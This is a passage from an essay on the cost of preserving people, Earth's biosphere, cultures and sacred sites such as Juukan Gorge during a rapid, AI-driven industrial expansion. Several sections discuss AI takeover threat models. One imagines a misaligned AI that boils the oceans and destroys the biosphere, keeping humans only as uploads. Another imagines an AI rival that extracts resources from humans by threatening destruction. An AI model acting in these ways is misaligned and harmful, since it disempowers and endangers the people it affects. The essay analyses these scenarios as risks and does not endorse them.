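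But this helps only if the upload is the person, or is at least as good as the person in the way that matters. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that a person continues wherever her consciousness of her past continues. On theories descended from his, someone survives if enough of her memories, intentions and character continue, and do so through the right kind of cause. An upload could meet that condition. People forget most of what happens to them and their characters slowly change, but we still count them as the same people at 30 and at 70.

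Others hold that each of us is a living human animal, a view Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997). If he is right, a computer running a model of someone's mind is no more that person than a very good portrait is. A scan that destroys the brain would kill the person, and the upload would be someone new with the same memories.

A scan that left the brain unharmed would raise a problem for Locke's side. The woman would get up from the table while her upload started running next door. They can't both be the same person as she was, since they are now two people, and few of us would agree to be killed then because the upload was doing well. If she would refuse to die after the scan, it is hard to see why she should accept a scan that kills her.

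Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care whether someone in the future is connected to us in memory and character, not whether that person is us. Two people can both have that connection. On his view she would lose little by dying after the scan, because ordinary survival consists of nothing deeper. Many readers have found his reasoning hard to fault but still struggle to live by his conclusion. It is also uncertain whether an upload would feel anything. If it wouldn't, Parfit's followers would have as much reason to refuse as Olson's.

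Bostrom's patient can wait for safer surgery, but better technology won't settle whether the person who wakes up is the person who went in. An upload with all her memories would sincerely report that she had survived, whether or not she had. The patient also can't easily keep her brain as a hedge, because tracing its connections with an electron microscope means slicing the tissue or milling it away.

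The expansion tax depends on whether people believe that uploading would preserve them. Suppose an owner's tax for keeping everyone she cares about alive is 10%, the same as for the forest. If they all believe that uploading preserves them and agree to it, her tax falls almost to nothing. If three in ten refuse, and their upkeep is average, it falls to 3%. Even if the owner is certain that her grandmother would survive the scan, her grandmother may think it would be fatal, and the owner must then either keep bearing the tax for her or overrule her.

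Uploading could solve the AI's problem even if Olson is right. To learn what a woman wants, an AI could ask a copy that reasons exactly as she does, whether or not the copy is really her. The copy would have to stay secret, though, because an attacker who stole it could try a million arguments on it, resetting it after each failure, and then present the successful one to her.

Anyone who refuses both storage and the scan still needs food, water and breathable air, which at present come from the living Earth.

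## Earth's biosphere

People could outlive the rest of Earth's biosphere in good enough shelters. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt imagines an AI that cares very slightly about people. It might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping everyone alive indoors, or it might scan their brains and run them as uploads. So an owner can't assume that spending resources to keep people alive will also save forests, reefs and soils. An owner who wants those to survive has to spend resources on them too, and they are on Earth, where every competitor starts.

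### A small planet in an inconvenient place

Earth holds almost none of the resources that competitors would be racing for. It intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence. The Sun is one of about 10^22 stars within reach. A civilisation that had settled them all would lose a negligible share of its energy by leaving Earth alone forever.

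At the start, all the mines, power stations and chip factories are on Earth, and the quickest way to build more is to dig up and heat whatever is nearest. An owner who spares the biosphere has to build more slowly, or move factories to the Moon and Mercury earlier than she otherwise would. Either way her probes leave later, and that delay accounts for nearly everything she loses by sparing the biosphere.

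Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the reachable universe a late start would lose. Light leaving here today could reach about 20 billion galaxies, and the expansion of space carries about three of them out of range every year. By volume, the reachable region shrinks by roughly one part in 5 billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of it. Like Bostrom, Ord judges a delay mainly by the proportion it loses, so a year's wait is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the launch safer, by even one part in 5 billion.

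These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which is the standard view among cosmologists, though Ord notes that it isn't settled. They also assume that no other civilisation is expanding towards us. Suppose one sets out from a billion light years away, both sides travel at nearly the speed of light, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. A year's delay then moves the border half a light year closer to us. If we have such neighbours in every direction, the delay loses us about three billionths of the galaxies we would otherwise reach, which is about fifteen times Ord's figure but still very small.

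A billionth of all resources corresponds to about five years' delay at Ord's rate, which makes it easier to judge Greenblatt's estimates. He thinks preserving Earth takes more resources than keeping people physically alive, which takes more than keeping them only as uploads.

| What the AI spares | Greenblatt's estimate | The same cost expressed the other way, by Ord's rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, as uploads | Perhaps a trillionth of all resources | Under two days' delay |
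| People, physically | Probably less than a month's delay | Less than one part in 60 billion |
| Earth's environment | Probably less than a billionth of all resources | Less than five years' delay |

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort, and nobody has designed the industry in his estimates. But the estimate for Earth has a lot of room for error. If sparing the biosphere took fifty years instead of five, a patient owner with no rivals would still lose only a hundred-millionth of what she could have had.

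### How much industry the surface can hold

Heat prevents industry from growing on Earth for a long time without causing harm, and this lengthens the delay. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so as industry adds heat, the surface warms until outgoing radiation again matches what comes in.

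Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, at a mean temperature of about 288 kelvin (15 °C). In a simple model, warming it to a temperature T takes an extra

240 · [(T/288)^4 − 1]

watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models of this kind to work out how a growing civilisation's heat would harm living things and eventually remove a planet's liquid water. Suppose a careful owner allows at most 6 °C of warming, which by the formula above takes about 20 watts per square metre. Present industry gives off about 0.04, so her limit lies at some 500 times today's energy use. That sounds remote, but it is only nine doublings. This warming would also come on top of any from greenhouse gases.

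A less careful owner could go further. Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith define the "Kelvin limit" in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) as the point where waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C. They calculate that energy use growing at a continuous rate r reaches it after about 10/r years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, quotes their result that the limit is 67 years away at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. However, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the calculation appears to start from all the energy humanity uses. The 67 years therefore apply only if all energy use grows as fast as AI's has. If all energy use doubled every year, the formula would give about 14 years.

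Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly redirect sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. But all the sunlight that reaches Earth is only about 9,000 times the energy people now use, so energy use could double only about thirteen times before reaching that limit, and plants need some of the sunlight. More efficient machines would let growth continue for longer, because output could double without energy use doubling. They would help less if their owners were competing, because each owner would have a reason to use the saved energy to run more machines.

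Whatever an owner feels about forests, then, the surface can host only the early part of her growth. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figures, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26. Getting from one to the other takes about 45 doublings. A careful owner has to move most of her industry off the planet after nine of them, and a careless one after about fourteen, unless her machines can work on a planet hotter than boiling water. Suppose industry doubles every twelve months on Earth and every eighteen months in space. The careful owner does five more doublings in space than the careless one, and loses two and a half years. (The eighteen months are invented, but a sole owner would lose only half a billionth of her resources.)

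### Who would bother to pay

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a small use of resources needs a motive. Keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house would take little effort, but you almost certainly don't do it. Most people don't feed the nearest anthill either. Keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, and an AI will use that power for them only if it prefers the result to anything else it could do with the same power.

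Eight hundred gigawatts is about 7% of the power humanity uses today and about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The AI would have to provide the same amount however much power it had, so the burden would be greatest early on, while its resources were limited. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the AI will start on Earth. It could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes.

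Later the AI would probably surround the Sun with collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would be possible but awkward, because collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would drift out of line with Earth. Infrared radiation from the collectors could also overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, is more hopeful about motives. It compares humanity to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources and carried no risk, and AI systems trained on human writing might inherit that much kindness. One reader objected that an AI might value early results above the long-term survival of humans, and so convert the biosphere into computers at once. The essay's author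 conceded in the comments that the option using the fewest resources might be to digitise everyone and start the industrial expansion on Earth immediately. That would save people, if uploads count as people, but nobody would then need the biosphere.

Greenblatt estimates a perhaps 85% chance that a misaligned AI in full control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He adds a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is competing with other AI systems it can't coordinate with, or never acts on the motive. His estimates cover only people. The biosphere's chances are presumably worse, since preserving it would take more resources and an AI could care about people without caring about other species.

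An AI would also have to care about people more than it might seem before it would delay its expansion to spare them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts killing a person as −1 and gaining a star for its own use as +1,000, and thought it would slow its expansion for the sake of 8 billion people. At Ord's rate, a year's delay loses about 2 trillion stars, or 2,000 trillion points, while killing everyone loses 8 billion points. The AI would therefore accept a delay of only about two minutes. To accept a whole year, it would have to value each person at more than 250 stars.

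The estimate of a billionth is therefore reassuring if an AI reserves a small share of its resources for lesser aims, or if a limited number of stars would satisfy it. It is much less reassuring if the AI values each additional star as much as the last. An owner who loves the biosphere has enough reason to preserve it, but she may share the planet with others who don't care about it.

### With and without a rival

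Suppose one owner controls all of Earth's industry and has no competitors within reach. With a three-year delay, she would lose about 0.6 billionths of the galaxies she could have settled. Even if she stopped her industry's growth for a thousand years, she would lose only 200 billionths.

Now suppose two owners of equal size each have industry that doubles every year. If one stops growing for a year to protect the biosphere, she ends the year at half her rival's size, and she stays at half if they grow at the same rate afterward. Her share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. She therefore loses a third of what she could have claimed, whereas a sole owner would lose only one part in 5 billion by waiting a year.

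Doubling every year is a considered guess. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how fast robots could build more robots once AI can direct them as well as people direct their own bodies. American factories produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running day and night under better management would shorten that to a year or less. Comparing a robot's price with the wages of the workers it could replace gives a similar estimate. Later doublings might take days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

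Faster growth makes the same delay far more expensive:

| Both industries double every | Size relative to the rival after a month's delay | After a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 94% | 50% |
| Six weeks | 61% | 0.2% |
| Week | 5% | Practically nothing |

This illustration leaves out a good deal. An owner who spares Earth would probably grow more slowly rather than stop. Growth can't go on at these rates for long, so if each owner had a fixed territory, the slower one would eventually fill hers and the delay would hardly matter. But if both were racing for unclaimed places, such as Mercury's metal or the best orbits around the Sun, the faster one could take most of them before the other arrived. The expansion tax for sparing Earth therefore ranges from a billionth to nearly everything, and it depends far more on rivalry than on Earth's size.

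Rivalry also makes the tax less useful. An owner can fence a forest, but she can't keep her rival's heat out of the air. If both owners build on the surface and their energy use doubles every year, they reach 6 °C of warming in about nine years. If one of them stops using energy altogether, the other reaches it alone in about ten, so her restraint delays the warming by one year. She would do better with an agreement that reserved Earth and bound them both.

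### Whether later wealth can make up for the loss

An owner under this kind of pressure might sacrifice the biosphere, win her share of the stars, and try to make up for the loss afterwards. Economists disagree about whether that could work in principle. Supporters of *weak sustainability* think each generation should pass on at least as much total capital as it received, but may replace natural capital with machines and knowledge of equal value. Supporters of *strong sustainability* think some natural things have no adequate substitute, so each generation has to maintain them separately.

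In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), the American economist John Krutilla gave a reason to expect natural places to become more valuable. Technology keeps making manufactured goods cheaper and more plentiful, but it can't produce another Grand Canyon. As people grow richer and have more of these goods, they will give up more of them to keep the canyon. Krutilla also counted the value that people place on a wilderness they never intend to visit, including some who he thought would be appalled to be there.

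Economists now express this idea as a rule. Let C be the quantity of manufactured goods, E the quantity of what nature provides, and σ the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other. In the usual model, nature's price relative to manufactured goods is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ). That price therefore grows at

(growth rate of C − growth rate of E) / σ.

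If manufactured goods grow by 2% a year, nature shrinks by 0.5%, and σ is 1.25, then nature's relative price rises by 2% a year and is about seven times as high after a century. If σ is 0.5, the price rises by 5% a year and is about 130 times as high after a century.

In a 2023 working paper, Moritz Drupp and colleagues estimated how fast nature's relative price rises in practice, using 749 pairs of income and willingness to pay from environmental surveys around the world. A 1% rise in income went with a rise of about 0.78% in what people would pay for nature, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.0. This figure is 1/σ in the model above, so σ is about 1.28. They estimated that the relative price rises by around 2.2% a year. For Germany, Jonas Heckenhahn and Drupp found that it had risen by more than 4% a year in recent decades.

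We can't tell from a rising price whether wealth can compensate for the loss. Suppose someone in the same model gives equal weight to nature and manufactured goods, and starts with one unit of each. The table shows how much her supply of manufactured goods would have to grow to fully make up for a loss of nature.

| Elasticity of substitution | If she loses half of nature | If she loses all of it |
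|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 1.28 | 1.8 times as much | About 23 times as much |
| 1 | Twice as much | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

With the middle estimate from Drupp's surveys, an owner whose industry doubled every year could make up for the loss of the whole biosphere in under five years. At the edge of the margin of error, where σ is 1, she never could. The equal weights in this calculation are invented. The surveys asked about things like cleaner rivers and better-protected woods, so the estimates are useful for valuing a wetland, but we can't infer from them what people would accept in return for the end of nature.

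Suppose an owner kept Earth's biosphere unchanged and grew rich anyway as output doubled 45 times. In the model, with σ at 1.28, nature's price in manufactured goods would be tens of billions of times higher than today, but its share of her wealth would be about a thousandth of what it is now. This suggests that she would refuse any ordinary offer for Earth and barely notice the expense of keeping it.

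### Finding out too late

The owner may not know how much she will care about the biosphere once she is rich. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this gives her an extra reason to keep it, even if she is not averse to risk.

In a simple example of their argument, an owner can develop a valley now or later, but can never undo the development. Developing it now brings 8 units in the first period and 10 in the second, a total of 18. Leaving it wild brings 5 units in the first period. In the second, the wild valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or 24 units, with equal chances. That averages 12, for a total of 17, so development seems slightly better.

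But this comparison leaves out her option to wait. If she leaves the valley wild for the first period and then learns that it is worth nothing, she can develop it and get 10. If she learns that it is worth 24, she can keep it. The second period is now worth 17 on average, which brings the total to 22. She can learn before deciding only if she leaves the valley wild at the start. That chance adds 5 units, which economists call the valley's *quasi-option value*.

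The argument for waiting is nearly decisive for an owner without rivals. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that, after long reflection, she will value the biosphere at a thousandth of everything else she could own. The expected loss from destroying it is then a billionth of her resources, which is enough to justify a five-year delay at Ord's rate. An owner whose rival doubles every year would learn just as much by waiting, but may lose a third of her share in the meantime. She might reasonably decide not to wait and later discover that this was a terrible mistake.

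### Promises to replace what a project destroys

Governments already allow a small version of the plan to destroy now and compensate later, by letting developers destroy one habitat if they create or protect another. Under a "no net loss" policy, a company that wants to build on a marsh should first try to avoid the damage, then reduce it, then repair what it can on the site. It makes up for any remaining damage with a *biodiversity offset* elsewhere.

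In *The ecological outcomes of biodiversity offsets under "no net loss" policies* (2019), Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues reviewed how well such policies had worked. They found 15,715 articles in English-language journals, but only 32 reported ecological results. Those 32 covered more than 300,000 hectares of offsets. About a third of the policies and individual offsets achieved no net loss, and most of these successes were in wetlands. Two-thirds of the world's offsets are in forests, but none of the four forest studies showed a success.

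The true success rate may be lower than a third, because most of the studies measured area, and a hectare of newly planted marsh may hold much less life than the hectare it replaced. The most commonly reported reason for success was a high multiplier, meaning that developers had to provide many hectares for each one they destroyed. An owner with a thousand stars could easily offer a million new forests for every old one, and with a better understanding of ecology than anyone has today, she might get them all to grow.

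Some people would still think she had failed. In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot considered a mining company that promises to restore a landscape exactly, and compared the result to a forged painting. People value a wild place partly because it came about without human design, and a perfect reconstruction lacks that history however many birds nest in it. Anyone who shares Cohen's conservatism will object even more readily, because "no net loss" is a claim about a total, and the marsh that the company drained is still gone.

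Defenders of offsets can fairly argue that a town needs houses and that, if a marsh will be drained anyway, an offset is better than none. This argument gives much less support to an owner who is still deciding whether to drain the marsh, particularly when her only evidence is that attempts at offsetting have failed about two times out of three.

How much of Earth a person must preserve depends on exactly what she values. If she only wants tigers to exist, she could keep a breeding population in an orbiting habitat with its own forest, which would take far fewer resources than preserving a planet. Preserving the mangroves of the Sundarbans, with the tigers that live there now, would require keeping industry out and keeping everyone's waste heat low enough for the trees to survive.

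## Living cultures, institutions and historic places

A culture exists because people practise it and others learn it from them, so it cannot be frozen for later, as an embryo can. Tigers bred in an orbiting habitat would inherit most of what makes them tigers, but children born there would have to learn their language, songs and manners from the people around them.

Carlsmith's distinction between the guard and the children also works differently here. A parent can replace the guard with a machine because nobody values the guarding for its own sake, but someone who loves a weaving tradition values the weaving itself. If a machine took over the weaving, the tradition would end even though cloth was still being made.

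### Record, practice and place

People who want to save a culture may want to preserve its practices, a record of it, or the places and objects that go with it.

| What someone wants kept | Can it wait? | What it needs in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A record, such as texts or recordings | Yes, once it exists | Copies in safe places |
| A movable object, such as a mask | Usually | Storage and a guard |
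| A site, such as a cave | Only while nobody damages it | Control of the ground it stands on |
| A continuous practice | No | People who keep doing it and teach others |

Records take up very little storage space. Ten thousand hours of recorded speech need about 300 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. But someone has to make the record while its subject still exists. *Traditional Owners utilise AI and drones to find thousands of new Murujuga* (Solon, 2026) describes Aboriginal people in Western Australia using drones and AI to find and record old rock engravings. The images could outlast the engravings, but they don't protect the rock.

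A practice lasts only if each generation passes it to the next, which at 28 years per generation means about 36 handovers in a thousand years. If each handover had a 98% chance of success (an invented figure), the practice would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting that long.

### Two languages that came back

Language revival seems to show that a cultural practice can wait. Hebrew stopped being anyone's first language some time after the second century. In the 1880s Eliezer Ben-Yehuda brought up his son in Jerusalem to speak only Hebrew, and teachers in Jewish farming settlements began to use it in class. Millions of people now speak it as their first language.

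Jews kept using Hebrew, though, during the roughly 1,700 years when it was not an everyday spoken language. They prayed and studied in it, and wrote letters, contracts and poems. Many of the people who revived spoken Hebrew had read the language since childhood.

Linguists disagree about how much of ancient Hebrew was revived. Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that the revivers inevitably carried over features of their mother tongues, above all Yiddish. He considers the result a hybrid, with verb forms and basic vocabulary largely from Hebrew and much of its sound and sentence structure from European languages. Others regard it as Hebrew that has changed a lot through contact with other languages, as many languages do. Most speakers today don't pronounce some of ancient Hebrew's throat consonants, and they use thousands of words that the revivers and their successors invented.

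Wampanoag, the language of a Native American people in what is now southeastern Massachusetts, is a harder test because its last fluent speakers died in the nineteenth century. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman, began a project to revive it, and she later studied linguistics with Kenneth Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked from a Bible printed in 1663 and from deeds, wills and letters that Wampanoag people had written in the language. Baird's daughter became the first child in over a century to grow up speaking it.

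The surviving texts, which include a Bible and a collection of land deeds, allowed linguists to recover much of the grammar. The colonial spelling often leaves the vowels uncertain, so they compared related Algonquian languages to work out sounds and fill gaps in the vocabulary. Speakers have also had to create words for modern things. The texts contain little evidence of how people joked or what they said to babies.

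A language can be kept as a record and revived later if its would-be speakers accept that the revived language will differ from the old one. Nobody can restore the unbroken transmission from grandparents to grandchildren. Waiting is also riskier than the Wampanoag and Hebrew cases suggest, because people hear about the revivals that worked. Few languages that fell out of everyday speech left records as rich as Wampanoag's, and only Hebrew has again become the everyday language of a whole society. Both also had living communities that wanted them back, and without such a community even a perfect archive would preserve only a record of the language.

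### Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto blasted ground at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, to extend an iron ore mine. The blast devastated two rock shelters that were part of the heritage of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. People had used one of them for about 46,000 years. According to *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, the company had four options for the mine, chose the only one that required destroying the shelters, and never presented the other three to the PKKP.

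The record of the site was excellent. Rio Tinto had paid for studies that recovered about 7,000 artefacts, including a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair that researchers matched genetically to the PKKP. It had also funded a documentary about what the shelters meant to the PKKP. The blast would have taken little from them if they had wanted only a record.

Burchell Hayes, whose grandfather gave the gorge its name, told the committee that the spirits of relatives come to rest there, including people who died recently. Elders also associate the area with pardu, a language that people in the Pilbara speak only during ceremonies. Hayes said his people held the land on loan from the old people, to pass on to their children. He said the blast had left "a gaping hole in our ability to pass on our heritage", so the loss of the site also damaged the practice of passing that heritage on.

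In *On Commodifying What Is Irreplaceable*, Mortimer argues that the PKKP's main objection wasn't to Rio Tinto having rights over the site. Whoever owned the shelters, the PKKP could still value them as a link with their ancestors, until somebody destroyed them. Nor was the problem that the price was too low. Mortimer distinguishes valuing something very highly from valuing it as irreplaceable. People making a choice first settle which options to consider, then compare how good they are. Someone who values a thing as irreplaceable rules out exchanging it at the first stage, so she never gets as far as naming a price. This would explain why people in psychological studies react with confusion and outrage when a researcher asks what they would charge for a gift from someone they love.

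Mortimer finds the same attitude towards an institution. When the authorities planned to close Dyett High School in Chicago after years of poor results, they proposed a new and better-funded school in its place. Residents protested for months and finally went on hunger strike for a month. They knew the school's faults, but had built their shared life around it. (It reopened in 2016 as a school for the arts, which wasn't the plan the strikers had put forward.)

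Hayes (2022) wrote in *The damage is done, but our work is not* that no amount of money could bring back what the blasts destroyed. Compensation can still pay for repairs or for protecting other places, and the PKKP have negotiated for both, but it can't leave them as well off as if the blasts had never happened.

Sparing the shelters would have cost Rio Tinto very little. Its chief executive estimated that the chosen plan was worth about $135 million more, from eight million tons of ore (Engineering News, *Rio Tinto's prize for blowing up ancient history*). That was roughly five days' profit for its iron ore business, which made about $4.6 billion in the first half of 2020. As with the biosphere, the low cost of preservation didn't help, because the people who cared about the site didn't make the decision. State law allowed the destruction, and the PKKP's agreements with the company barred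 them from contesting it.

Rio Tinto lost far more than it gained. Its chief executive and two other senior executives resigned, though Monash Lens' *Moral lessons unlearned* notes that they took $40 million with them. According to Mortimer, a moratorium on mining around the gorge has put much more than $135 million of ore out of reach. The committee called for Rio Tinto to pay for a full reconstruction of the shelters. Elliot's objection to restored landscapes applies to any such reconstruction, but not to repairing what survives of the gorge, including its damaged spring.

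In 2022 Rio Tinto agreed to fund a foundation that the traditional owners control, and a new "keeping place" for cultural materials. According to the PKKP Aboriginal Corporation's *PKKP and Rio Tinto Sign Landmark Agreement* (2025), a further agreement three years later has the two sides plan mines together from before exploration begins, so that they can remove important places from the plan before the company has spent heavily on it. It also provides for buffers, fencing and limits on blasting near sites. State law has improved less. Western Australia brought in a new heritage act in July 2023 and abandoned it within five months, returning to an amended version of the 1972 act that had permitted the blast. The inquiry's final report, the Northern Australia Committee's *A Way Forward*, called Juukan Gorge an extreme example of something still happening across the country.

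### Taking a place as given

Cohen's defence of existing things seems to fit the shelters well. Switzer (2023), in *Placed*, thinks it is broadly right but too centred on humans. Cohen starts with a person who cherishes a thing, whereas Switzer sees people as part of a place, along with its other species, its dead and its rivers, and thinks they learn to value things by living there. On this view, place belongs among the things that Cohen said we should accept as given, rather than among the items we weigh against each other.

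This comes closer to Hayes's testimony than Cohen's eraser does. Hayes called the gorge an anchor that holds his people to their country. Someone who sees a place that way would lose part of herself if she lost it, and becoming attached to another cave wouldn't make up for that loss.

Switzer objects to uprooting people, and to change so fast that they forget what sustains them. She accepts that places are living and change, that people may leave them, and that migrants can come to belong somewhere new. Her main example comes from the Nahua of Tlaxcala, in colonial Mexico. In 1553 their lords complained about cochineal, a red dye from an insect that lives on cactus. European demand had led commoners to plant the cactus everywhere within eight or nine years. Maize, chillies and beans became expensive, weeds took over fields, and newly rich growers neglected their duties and showed off.

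The complaint is good evidence that a market can transform a community within a decade, but weaker evidence that the community was worse off, because the lords had their own reasons to dislike commoners who no longer needed them. Some growers may have been glad to neglect those duties, but food shortages would have hurt people who never grew cochineal.

### What a practice costs a competitor

The growers gave up customs that took time away from making money. Any practice that takes up working hours reduces what a community can produce for as long as the practice continues. Suppose two communities live by their own labour, reinvest what they can and would each grow by 5% a year if they did nothing but work. One spends a tenth of its working time on ceremonies and the other spends none, so the first community's growth falls in proportion, to 4.5%. After a century it is about 60% as rich as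 the other, and after five centuries it is less than a tenth as rich. The ceremonies take the same share of everyone's time however rich the community becomes, much as the church gave away a fixed percentage each year.

A practice that needs only a fixed number of people is much easier to sustain. A country of millions can support a hundred weavers with little effort, but a language with four hundred speakers may need nearly all of them to survive. Speaking it takes no time away from work, but it gives them access to fewer customers and books than a large language would, and parents may decide that their children need the larger language more.

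If machines eventually do all the competitive work, as Carlsmith expects, how people spend their time will no longer affect the competition. A village could dance all day and fall behind only by the resources used to feed and house the dancers. Time spent on culture sets a community back more before then, while people's work still earns most of its income.

During that period a culture can also survive by changing. Its members might shorten a ceremony, move it to the weekend and sell tickets. Each step may be sensible, and people may be happy with the result, but someone who valued the original ceremony may not recognise it. In a passage that Switzer quotes, Cohen worries that each change makes people less sensitive to the next. He concludes that we should sometimes stop short of the change that looks best to us now, because once we have made it we will want to go further. People could use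 this argument to block good changes as easily as bad ones, for example in a society that had just begun to let women vote.

### When culture no longer needs people

Culture has so far depended on people to create it, pass it on and enjoy it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this dependence has helped keep culture broadly good for us. A custom that killed or impoverished everyone who adopted it would tend to run out of followers. The protection was imperfect, since harmful customs such as foot-binding lasted for centuries.

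AI could weaken that protection. It can already write songs, tell stories and keep people company, and AI systems may increasingly learn from and respond to one another's work. Ideas could then spread because they suit machines or hold people's attention, even if they don't benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen alongside similar changes in the economy and government. States that no longer need their citizens' labour would have less reason to listen to them. They could also use AI to shape what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to organise against these changes. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

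The argument doesn't show that human traditions must die out. People still play chess, although machines have beaten the best players for decades. A tradition can continue without economic use as long as its members have food, free time and a reason to care about it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people will keep control of those things. The same automation that would make the villagers' dancing almost free would also leave nobody depending on the villagers.

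### Who may change a culture

Every practice that someone now wants to save was once new. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that cultures live by changing and borrowing, and that protecting one favoured version of a culture damages its ability to adapt. Jürgen Habermas similarly argued that we can't protect cultures as we protect species, because a tradition survives only if its members remain free to examine and reject it. On this view, the members' freedom to continue or change a practice is what deserves protection.

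That freedom is easier to protect than any particular practice. If young weavers become programmers because they prefer programming, nothing has gone wrong. But protecting the freedom can't wait either, because the people who need it are alive now. It also requires more than the absence of force. The committee found that mining companies in effect offered traditional owners take-it-or-leave-it agreements, and that refusing meant losing royalties, training and jobs. A community that gives up a site on those terms hasn't freely altered its culture, so Waldron's view doesn't excuse what happened at Juukan Gorge.

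People who haven't been born yet will inherit the freedom to change their culture. Christiano lists value drift over generations as one way his strategy-stealing assumption could fail, since an AI's aims might not drift. But his concern for what people would want on reflection gives him reason to accept a good deal of drift. Later generations may see mistakes that we can't, as we see some of our ancestors' mistakes, and locking in today's values would prevent them from correcting ours. Drift also needn't reduce humanity's share of resources, because what one generation gives up goes to the next generation rather than to the AI.

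Whether that is a comfort depends on what a person values. A woman who hopes her descendants will live wisely can accept that they may want things she never imagined. But if she wants them to speak her grandmother's language, she loses something when they give it up, even if they thought carefully first. She can pay for teachers and recordings, but the language will stay in use only if her grandchildren choose to speak it to their own children.

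## Threats against what cannot be moved, and bargains that protect it

A tied value can expose the person who holds it to threats as well as upkeep costs. Suppose the forest owner's rival demands half of what she owns in exchange for leaving the forest alone. She can't move the forest out of reach, and no other forest would satisfy her. If she would rather keep only the forest than lose it, she will give up everything else to save it, however little she pays the rangers.

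The Eudaimonians, who want happy lives anywhere, are much harder to threaten. If a rival threatens one of their hundred star systems, they will give up at most what one system is worth, because the other ninety-nine serve them just as well.

### Why owners who can't leave pay more

Economists call a similar problem *hold-up*. One party to a deal waits until the other has committed to something that is hard to move or sell elsewhere, and then demands better terms. In a 1978 example from Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, a publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying it off costs $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore cut its payment by almost $2,000, and the owner will keep printing because every alternative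 is worse.

The second customer limits the press owner's loss to $2,000. The forest's owner has no substitute for her forest, so a threat against it puts everything it is worth to her at risk.

Taxes fall hardest on things that can't move, for much the same reason. If a field earns 100 a year and investors expect a return of 5%, it sells for 2,000. A permanent tax of 20 a year lowers the price to 1,600, and the present owner bears the whole loss even if she sells at once. If a small country taxed factory profits at the same rate, investors would build elsewhere until pre-tax profits rose again, and workers and landowners would bear much of the tax. Montesquieu thought in 1748 that rulers had begun to govern more wisely because merchants could now send their wealth abroad on paper.

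John Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining with threats suggests a rough price for safety. If carrying out a threat would cost the victim h and the threatener c, a deal saves them h + c in total. If they share that saving equally, the victim pays

(h − c)/2.

If a forest is worth 90 units to its owner and an arsonist would spend 2 units burning it, the owner pays the arsonist 44 units, half the difference, to leave it alone. The same formula gives a negative payment for a star system worth 1 unit to the Eudaimonians, so it isn't worth attacking at a cost of 2 units.

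An arsonist who could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand might get nearly all 90. Paying also leaves the forest where it was, so the arsonist can threaten it again. The *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* records that the English bought off Viking armies with 10,000 pounds of silver in 991, 16,000 in 994 and 24,000 in 1002.

### What a small rival can threaten

According to Christiano's symmetry argument, humans with 99% of the world's resources would get about 99% of the future. The argument assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, and it can fail if the AI with the remaining 1% can threaten destruction. The humans could build 99 times as many weapons, but making the same threat would achieve little if the AI had nothing comparable to lose. The outcome of a bargain depends on what each side values as well as on how much it holds, so the AI might end up with far more than 1%.

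Assadi gives North Korea as a present-day example. Its economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. South Korea can buy as much artillery as it wants, but it can't move Seoul's more than nine million people out of range.

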